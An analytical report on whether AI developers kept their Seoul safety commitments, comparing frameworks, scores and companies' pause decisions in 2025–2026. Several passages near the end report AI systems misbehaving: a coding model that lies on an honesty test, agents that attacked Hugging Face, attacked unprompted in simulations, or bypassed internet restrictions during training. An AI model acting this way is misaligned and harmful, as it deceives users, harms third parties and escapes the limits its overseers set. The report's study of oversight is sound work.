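Most of the published frameworks contain what Seoul asked for, but only in outline. All twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 described safeguards and some form of oversight, and nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Only six set out conditions for halting both deployment and development, although the Seoul text calls for both. Companies were much better at covering a subject than at committing to a standard that someone could test a model against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave the twelve a median score of 18%. But its criteria go far beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score doesn't by itself mean that a company broke its promise.

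### A checklist from the Seoul text

Each of the eight numbered commitments can serve as a checklist item. The last column is an interpretation, because the signatories never agreed on what would count as failure.

| Commitment | What the text demands | What would count as missing |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | No account of when the company tests its models, or for which severe risks |
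| II. Thresholds | Set out the point at which a severe risk is intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close a model comes | No threshold, or one so vague that nobody could tell whether a model had crossed it |
| III. Mitigations | Articulate how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights | A list of safeguards with no link to any threshold |
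| IV. Reaching a threshold | Set out "explicit processes", including a halt if mitigations can't do enough | No procedure, or one that leaves the company free to do nothing |
| V. Better assessment | Keep investing in assessment and mitigation, and monitor whether mitigations are still adequate | No plan to improve the tests or recheck the safeguards |
| VI. Internal accountability | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | No person or body with responsibility for the framework |
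| VII. Public transparency | Publish how the company implements I to VI, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details | No undertaking to publish results, in the framework or elsewhere |
| VIII. Outsiders | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | No explanation, not even that nobody does |

Gaps under commitments II, III and IV are the most serious, because there companies promised to "set out" thresholds and processes and to "articulate" their approach to mitigations, which they can only do in writing. Companies also promised to assess risks and to invest in better methods, but they could do both without mentioning them in their frameworks. Still, the drafters expected a framework to deal with the first six commitments, since commitment VIII refers to the framework "as described under I-VI". *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a proposal for judging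 these documents, also treats the Seoul text as a list of elements that frameworks should include. Gaps under VII and VIII matter least, because a company can publish its test results or explain the role of outsiders elsewhere, such as in a system card.

The vaguest demand, and one of the most important, comes at the end of the text that AGORA reproduces, where the drafters added that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold. A threshold doesn't have to be a number, because companies may define it by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used. But the drafters didn't specify who should be able to make the assessment. If the company's own experts are enough, a threshold such as "meaningful" help to a novice might pass, because the experts can run a trial and decide what is meaningful. If outsiders should be able to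 check too, the wording has to be much more specific. Commitment II assigns the assessment to the company, which supports the lenient reading, though it's hard to see why companies would publish thresholds that only they can apply.

### How many frameworks have each element

METR compared the twelve frameworks on nine common elements and recorded which companies had included each one. Because METR was describing the field rather than auditing compliance with the Seoul commitments, its elements match those commitments only roughly.

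| Seoul commitment | Nearest element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | When and how often to test | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| I | Drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| II | Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| III | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 of 12 | None |
| III | Security of model weights | 11 of 12 | Naver |
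| IV | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| IV | Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| V, loosely | Plans to update the policy | 12 of 12 | None |
| VI and VIII | Accountability | 12 of 12 | None |

No element corresponds to public transparency, and updating a policy is only distantly related to investing in better tests. The accountability element covers both internal and external oversight, which the Seoul text treats separately, so a company could get credit for it even if one kind of oversight were much weaker than the other.

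The frameworks from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contain all nine elements. Amazon's lacks one, Magic's two, xAI's three, Naver's and Nvidia's four each, and Cohere's five. The six complete frameworks are also the only ones with conditions for halting both deployment and development, and Cohere's is the only one with conditions for neither.

The count for thresholds may be slightly too low for judging compliance with Seoul. METR looked for capability thresholds, but the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on estimates of risk. Nvidia, which got no credit, calculates risk as "likelihood x severity x observability". This formula would become a threshold if Nvidia also fixed the score at which it would refuse to release a model.

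Other counts may be too generous, because an element can be present in a very weak form. METR credits xAI with conditions for halting deployment, but Stelling and colleagues quote the company as saying it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Since this wording leaves xAI free not to shut anything down, it is doubtful whether the company has set out the "explicit processes" that commitment IV calls for. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute went further and concluded that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to its deployment decisions.

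### OpenAI's framework and Cohere's

Comparing two frameworks item by item makes it easier to see how a detailed one differs from a thin one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) is one of the most detailed. (Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's a point higher, but Anthropic has since replaced the version they read.) Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework had the lowest score of the twelve.

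| Commitment | OpenAI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Tests for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement risks, with several methods for drawing out capabilities | Rates the likelihood and severity of harms, but sets no schedule for tests |
| II. Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels for each risk | None |
| III. Mitigations | "Potential safeguards" for High models, much less detail for Critical ones | A list of measures, not tied to any level of capability |
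| IV. Reaching a threshold | No deployment at High until risks are "sufficiently minimized", and a halt to development at Critical | No conditions for a halt |
| V. Better assessment | Invests in "science-backed evaluations" | Plans to update the framework |
| VI. Internal accountability | An advisory group reviews, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive delegates authority to the chief scientist |
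| VII. Public transparency | Test results and reasons for "major deployments" | Names the risks it tracks, with no promise to report on them |
| VIII. Outsiders | Security audits, and tests of safeguards where OpenAI thinks them necessary | "Independent third-party penetration testing" and outside red-teaming |

OpenAI can point to something under each of the eight commitments. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. But it gives no measure for when risk is "sufficiently minimized", and its leadership can accept any remaining risk and decide without the advisory group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override that group. The Seoul commitments don't require this, because companies agreed to assign responsibility but can choose who gets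 it.

Cohere's framework has clearer gaps. It sets no thresholds, which also undermines whatever it offers under commitments III and IV, because both depend on having thresholds. It lists measures such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring outputs, but doesn't make clear what more the company would do if its next model were much more dangerous.

It's also debatable whether the framework is "focused on severe risks", as the signatories promised. It covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These are serious, but the other frameworks mostly deal with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. METR counts Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks, though it notes that both emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than catastrophes. A stricter reader might exclude one or both, which would leave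 eleven or ten published frameworks.

Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and AI that acts or copies itself autonomously, because it considers studies of these dangers "limited in their methodological maturity". Few companies explain why they leave a risk out. Cohere also explained more clearly than any other company how it decides which risks to put first. Like Samsung, it could add that it has no frontier model and so has little to report. But neither argument explains why it set no threshold for the risks it does cover, such as malware.

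### Scores from established risk management

Stelling and colleagues carried out their study at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They based 65 weighted criteria on practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They then scored twelve frameworks on each criterion from 0% to 100%. A score of 10% means that a company barely acknowledged the subject, 50% that it covered it moderately well with important gaps, and 90% that its coverage was excellent. Promises worded with "may" scored lower than promises worded with "will".

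One researcher scored the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency. The researchers read only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers, because they regard frameworks as the companies' formal commitments. The paper first came out in December 2025, and the scores below are from the March 2026 revision.

| Company | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
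|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
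| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best existing practices combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row combines the highest score any company earned on each criterion. A company that copied all of these practices would score 54%, three times the median.

The paper also gives this figure as 51%, in the abstract and elsewhere, but 54% is the better figure. The totals differ only because the lower one uses 28% for risk analysis instead of 39%. The 28% is OpenAI's own score, which would be the combined best only if no company had beaten OpenAI on any risk analysis criterion. But G42 scored 90% to OpenAI's 10% for describing how well a company must secure dangerous models. Some companies' scores also vary by a few points between parts of the paper, so Meta's one-point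 lead over Google DeepMind means very little.

The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. This doesn't show that they favoured G42, since a company that takes advice from people with firm views on what a framework should contain will naturally do well when those people mark it. But it makes G42's result weaker evidence of how a company does on its own.

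Many of the criteria have no counterpart in the Seoul text. The signatories never promised to appoint an executive in charge of risk, have internal auditors examine their risk management, express the risk they accept as a combination of probability and severity, or let outside testers publish findings without interference. All twelve companies assessed scored zero on the last of these. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark" and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. OpenAI received a third of the available points but covered the whole Seoul checklist, at least in outline.

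Other low scores do concern things the companies agreed to. Commitment II, for example, calls for companies to take advice on thresholds from governments and other trusted outsiders. When Stelling and colleagues looked for outside guidance on how much risk to accept, nearly every company got zero. Google DeepMind got 10%, for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums. Companies may consult their governments without writing about it, and the text says only that they "should" take this advice, but their frameworks contain almost no evidence that they did.

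All twelve frameworks address accountability, but the scores show large differences in how well they do so. Commitment VI calls for roles and responsibilities, yet half of the companies scored 10% or less for making clear who is responsible for managing risks. Microsoft scored highest, at 75%, because it delegates that authority to designated senior executives. On outside audits and reviews, which are closer to commitment VIII, G42 scored 90% and Anthropic 75%, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored 10% each.

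### Grades for the 2026 versions

The Future of Life Institute used evidence up to 3 June 2026 for its summer index, so it could take account of newer frameworks, including Anthropic's rewritten policy. The index covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Seven experts in AI research and governance read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they reviewed. They graded against absolute standards, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

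| Company | Grade for safety framework | Signed in Seoul? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| Meta | C- | Yes |
| xAI | D | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
| Mistral | F | Yes |

The five companies that both studies cover rank in the same order as in the SaferAI scores, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. This only partly confirms SaferAI's results, because the Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for this domain from SaferAI, which also supplied much of the evidence, though the panel did its own grading.

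According to the institute, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, yet both got a D-, one step below xAI, which has published one. The institute says the two D- grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. That may be a fair way to judge oversight of a company's risks, but it makes the grades a poor measure of whether a company did what it promised in Seoul. On that question, Z.ai and Mistral are in the same position, because both signed the commitments and neither has published a framework.

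The institute concluded that, overall, the frameworks "have weak teeth". It found that even the fuller versions of 2026 sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. At Google DeepMind, for example, it couldn't tell which internal body could stop a deployment independently of the company's executives.

### Headings and measurable standards

A company can supply four of METR's nine elements by adding a section on the subject, since any description of safeguards, security, oversight or future updates earns the credit. The other five require a more definite commitment: a threshold, a condition for halting, a schedule of tests, or a way of making sure that tests bring out everything a model can do. Companies supplied the first four in 47 of 48 possible cases (98%) and the other five in 42 of 60 (70%).

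The sorting is debatable. For instance, the security of model weights could go in the harder group, because the Seoul text specifies "robust" security. Moving it would change the rates to 100% for the easier group and 74% for the harder one. The gap between the rates comes entirely from the six companies with incomplete frameworks, which supplied 23 of 24 elements in the easier group and 12 of 30 in the harder one.

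The six complete frameworks differ in how specific they are, which a yes-or-no count can't show. The scores from Stelling and colleagues are more useful here because several pairs of criteria cover the same subject, once in words and once in figures. Comparing the scores within each pair keeps the subject constant.

| What the company has to define | Best score for a description in words | Scores for a figure |
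|---|---|---|
| The most risk it will accept | 75% (Meta) | None above 10% |
| The capabilities that call for safeguards | 50% (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI) | Eight of twelve at 10% or less |
| How secure a dangerous model must be | 90% (G42) | Ten of twelve at zero |
| How well safeguards must prevent misuse | 75% (OpenAI) | None above 10% |

Companies were therefore much more willing to describe a standard than to put a number on it. For misuse, the researchers suggest, as an example, a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time, but no framework contains anything like it.

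The Seoul text doesn't require numbers, though, and words can be precise enough to test. One of Meta's thresholds concerns a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. Someone could test this by setting up such a network and seeing whether the model gets in. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement does include a figure. It requires progress equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By contrast, its threshold for "High" biological risk is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice. OpenAI makes this more precise by specifying a comparison with the tools available in 2021, but two experts could still disagree about whether the help in the same trial was meaningful.

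Microsoft defends setting thresholds in words rather than numbers on the grounds that words "offer important flexibility" while people are still learning how to assess these risks. This is reasonable, since a number chosen too early could lead a company to release a dangerous model or stop work on a harmless one. But a threshold in words also lets the company decide what it meant after seeing the test results.

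### Frameworks that were meant to change

The companies' best defence is that nobody expected finished documents. The Seoul text refers to "the evolving state of the science" and allows signatories to change their approach, and commitment V implies that their methods will need improving. They also had little to copy. In September 2024, five months before the deadline, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted only four companies with a framework and found only one source that proposed criteria for judging one.

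This defence is strongest for dangers that researchers don't yet know how to prevent, since it would be unfair to expect proven safeguards against them. Measures against one such danger, losing control of an AI system, have the lowest scores for treating risks, with a median of 6%. For this danger, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly describe research they intend to do or behaviour they would like to see.

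The defence is much weaker for governance, where the best existing practices add up to 75%, 55 points above the median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that mature practices exist in banking, aviation and other industries, but that most AI companies haven't adopted them. For analysing risks, they report a gap of only 11 points and suspect that good methods are still missing. With the corrected figure of 39%, that gap is 22 points, so the contrast with governance is smaller than they thought, but it still supports their explanation.

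Some of the Seoul commitments never depended on new science either, such as naming the person responsible for a framework or deciding how often to test models. Naver scored only 10% overall, but it promised to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. Most companies made no firm commitment to regular testing, and Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve at 10% or less on this point. Such promises may also be easier for a company that isn't racing to build the strongest models.

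Some frameworks became less exact in later versions, when they should have become more exact if they were meant to improve with the science. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 added new risks, including harmful manipulation, but made several thresholds vaguer. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress from 2020–2024 as an example of a dangerous acceleration, while version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". In the final version of its framework, xAI changed the draft's "would" to "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards.

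The Seoul text permits such changes only if companies publicly explain them. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for Google's and xAI's changes, but credit Anthropic with explaining its 2026 rewrite at length. Unless Google and xAI gave their reasons somewhere the researchers didn't look, the missing explanations are better evidence of a broken Seoul promise than any of the low scores, because the duty to explain a change is definite and easy to meet.

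This defence is weakest for the companies that have apparently never revised their frameworks. Cohere, for example, could have added a threshold at any time since February 2025.

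## Did companies keep the promise to hold back models that are too dangerous?

No signatory is known to have released a model while admitting that it was too dangerous under the company's own rules. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each company writes its own rules and judges its own models against them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their most advanced work in the summer and autumn of 2026, mostly without a published rule that clearly required it.

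### One test result, eight possible companies

In the last sentence of Seoul commitment IV, companies promise to halt a model if mitigations can't keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company judges the risk for itself, because the preceding sentence, in the text AGORA reproduces, says companies go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough.

Suppose a company asks 200 people without specialist training to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure on paper, and lets half of them use its new model. Thirty of the 100 people with the model produce a workable plan, compared with 10 of the 100 without it, a gain of 20 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 5.5 points, so the true gain could plausibly be between 9 and 31 points. The company also finds that one in ten users can get past its safeguards.

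It now has to decide where the threshold lies, what to do when the test leaves doubt, and how much protection the safeguards give.

| Intolerable gain | If the test leaves doubt | If one user in ten beats the safeguards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | Assume the model has reached the threshold | Assume the method spreads, so all 20 points remain | Halt |
| 35 points | Assume the model has reached the threshold | Assume the method spreads | Release, because even 31 points is tolerable |
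| 15 points | Wait for proof that it has | Assume the method spreads | Release, because the true gain may be only 9 points |
| 15 points | Assume the model has reached the threshold | Count only the one in ten, which leaves 2 points | Release with safeguards |

With two options for each of the three decisions, there are eight possible companies. The four not in the table would also release the model. Only the company that takes the cautious view every time would halt, but all eight could honestly claim to have kept the Seoul promise.

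How companies handle uncertainty may matter most in practice, because tests are often inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

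### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the core of this promise and listed the Seoul commitments among those it helped to satisfy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it on 24 February 2026.

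| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels" | Safeguards that Anthropic plans to maintain whatever others do, and delays in certain competitive situations |
| Doubt about a threshold | Act as though the model has passed it | Explain the evidence and the reasoning in a Risk Report |
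| Safeguards for the most capable models | Required, though the strictest were still undefined | Recommended to the whole industry, but Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Effect of competitors | Absent from the summary of the main promise | Decides whether Anthropic has promised to delay |

Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it has contained the risk at least as well.

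Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, the situation Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy. In April Anthropic added that it may also pause in other cases. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps this addition and says the company "would strongly consider pausing". This wording is more open-ended than the exact promise it replaced, because Anthropic could strongly consider a pause and then carry on.

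Anthropic has also changed the definition of "highly capable", which determines when both promises apply. The July version includes models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic says this is because a steady pace might well continue, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The new definition may be better, but the company can still change it as its models get close to meeting it.

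The rewrite did add some checks. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports must acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky. If Anthropic relies heavily on the comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

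### Anthropic's reasons, and whether it broke its word

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It also blames ambiguous thresholds, slow government action, and safeguards that no company can achieve alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, says in a report that its highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

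Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for that, because a weakened definition would have been much harder for outsiders to notice than a public retreat.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", Gallagher reports. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Still, his account shows the weakness of the Seoul clause, since the people who decide whether a model has reached a threshold also know what their company would lose from a halt.

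The timing of the rewrite invites suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the company's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. The old rule on doubt might therefore soon have applied.

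But crossing that threshold alone would not have required a halt. Version 2.2 called for stronger security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had introduced that level of security for some models in May 2025, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. So there is no good evidence that it dropped the promise to release a particular model.

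People disagree about whether Anthropic broke the promise. Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on that post on LessWrong replied that the old text read as unconditional, which makes the change "massive". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitment broken.

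Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy, so it didn't break the policy's own terms. But the summary didn't mention competitors, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, so if a company can withdraw the promise for that reason, outsiders shouldn't have relied on it much.

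The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors release. If Anthropic released a model above its threshold because a rival had released a worse one, it would seem to break commitment IV. Anthropic could argue that the text allows companies to base thresholds on "other relevant risk factors", which could include what is already on the market. It could also point out that companies may change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", if they explain why in public. Read literally, this would let a company drop even the promise to halt, the strictest one, by explaining why in a blog post. The wording doesn't clearly prevent this, though the drafters almost certainly didn't want it.

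### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index said OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements "contingent upon competitor behaviors". The index reports that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated on its own. Reviewers saw the same flaw at every developer: "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". They called this a "moving goalpost". One thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere.

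The criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI is easier to assess than that of Google DeepMind and Meta, because the index's main findings don't quote the wording those two changed. In December 2025, METR still counted all four among the six companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment. Unless Google DeepMind changed its framework again after that, "voided" may be too strong.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This may have affected how harshly they judged the companies, but Anthropic describes its own change in much the same way as they do.

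Executives have defended the retreat by citing competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

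This argument is reasonable when several companies are about to build equally dangerous models, because a halt by one of them would prevent little. It is much weaker when one company is clearly ahead, as Anthropic acknowledges in its new policy. All these companies also knew they were competing when they signed the halt clause in May 2024, and none asked for an exception.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But they wanted developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. As the Future of Life Institute points out, no company offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

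### GPT-5.3-Codex and a missing safeguard

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as reaching the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also required safeguards at that level against misalignment, the danger that a coding model like this one pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but later acknowledged in the report that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

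OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another outside critic, thought the wording was clear. This account comes from Gallagher, who writes on behalf of The Midas Project, so OpenAI might have put its case more favourably.

Even if OpenAI is right about what it intended, its safeguard may never come into force, because it applies only to models with long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no robust way to test for. Given that uncertainty, Anthropic's old rule would have required treating the model as though it had the capability.

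OpenAI probably didn't break the last sentence of commitment IV, because it never concluded that the remaining risk was intolerable. If The Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI broke its own framework, and therefore also the Seoul promise to follow its processes. No independent body could rule on this before or after the release.

### xAI's numerical limit

Even a numerical limit left room for dispute. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

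Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control may be greater with a coding agent, because it acts instead of just talking. That seems right, and of these cases, this one comes closest to a plain breach. Nobody disputed the limit or the score, so xAI could only argue that the rule covered other models. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she must mean the rate of lying, since she places it just below the limit. A fixed limit gives companies a reason to aim for it, though a one-point margin doesn't prove that xAI did.

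### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for halting development at its "Critical" level. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later.

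OpenAI released Astra at the level where its own rules called for a halt, but the natural reading of those rules is that the halt lasts only until adequate safeguards exist. OpenAI reserved Astra's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In effect, the company held back the most dangerous abilities instead of the whole model, which the Seoul clause permits if the restrictions work.

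OpenAI therefore seems to have acted at least partly under a written rule. As a precaution, it restricted work on Astra 25 days before it confirmed the rating. But it paused only some of the work, which a strict critic could object to. It's also uncertain which wording of the rule applied by September, because Axios had reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company planned to change its rules.

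It is harder to tell whether the restrictions reduced the risk enough. Refusing dangerous requests protects against users who want to attack someone, but it does less to stop a model from attacking without being asked. A pre-release version of Astra sometimes did this in British government simulations with its cyber filters switched off. Those tests don't show how the public version behaves, but they suggest that misuse was only part of the danger.

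### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

| Decision | Written rule that might have required it | How the company seems to have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, first half of 2026 | None, since its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks | Separate decision |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, summer | None that clearly applied | Separate decision after an incident |
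| Anthropic pauses some training and tests, summer | Neither of its promises to delay, as far as is publicly known | Separate decision |
| OpenAI pauses work with tools on its top models, September | Possibly the halt at Critical | After an incident, with no rule cited in press reports |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Possibly the same rule | After internal tests, with no rule cited in press reports |

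Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public as a precaution, though no threshold in its safety policy required this. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, for under $50 in some runs. Version 2.2 of the policy had listed cyberattacks only as a capability that needed more study, and the table of thresholds in version 3.0 leaves them out. In June, Anthropic released a successor with more safeguards.

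OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing to deploy. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's framework probably would have allowed it to continue, because the thresholds are based on what a model can do, not on incidents, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical at the time of the attack.

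Anthropic reported a similar step on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, six months after it dropped its broader promise to pause. So Anthropic still paused some work without that promise, but a halt that let a competitor overtake the company would be a much harder test than these short, limited pauses.

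OpenAI's September pause went further. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that, after an agent got round the internet restrictions in a training run, the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Astra was already rated Critical by then. If Astra's safeguards during development had failed, the framework arguably required a halt again, so OpenAI may have done what its rules required without saying so.

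OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to what the Seoul signatories promised. The company had planned a public release in October but shelved it because internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It is much less clear that OpenAI was acting on its 2024 commitments, since it had just been through months of embarrassing incidents and official scrutiny.

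OpenAI has said it will resume the paused training only when it is confident in additional safeguards. Unless it publishes what would make it confident, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it restarts because it has solved the problem or because it can't wait any longer.

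## What besides the wording explains which commitments were kept?

The kind of company explains more of the record than the wording does. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, earned 74.4% of the points for the White House commitments, while the other ten signatories earned 40.7%. That gap is about four times the gap between specific and open-ended promises. Companies also did well on promises that helped them sell their products, and on some they were already keeping when they signed. Law can't explain much of the White House scores, which stop at the end of 2024, but it has probably influenced much of what companies have published since.

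### Forum members and early signatories

The six Forum members had the six highest scores. Amazon and Meta, the lowest-scoring members, had 20 points each, and IBM, the highest-scoring non-member, had 16. If membership were unrelated to the scores, the members would have had a one in 8,008 chance of filling the top six places. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the right one is much harder to identify.

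Companies earned some points just for being Forum members, because Wang and colleagues accepted membership as evidence of information sharing. Without the two questions where this happened, the gap between members and other companies is still 30 points, down from 34. Companies also got 36 points by default, for promises that didn't apply to them. Leaving those out widens the gap to 40 points, because 31 of the 36 went to companies outside the Forum.

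The researchers also found that companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. This mostly repeats the first finding, because both comparisons divide the companies in almost the same way.

| Signed | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
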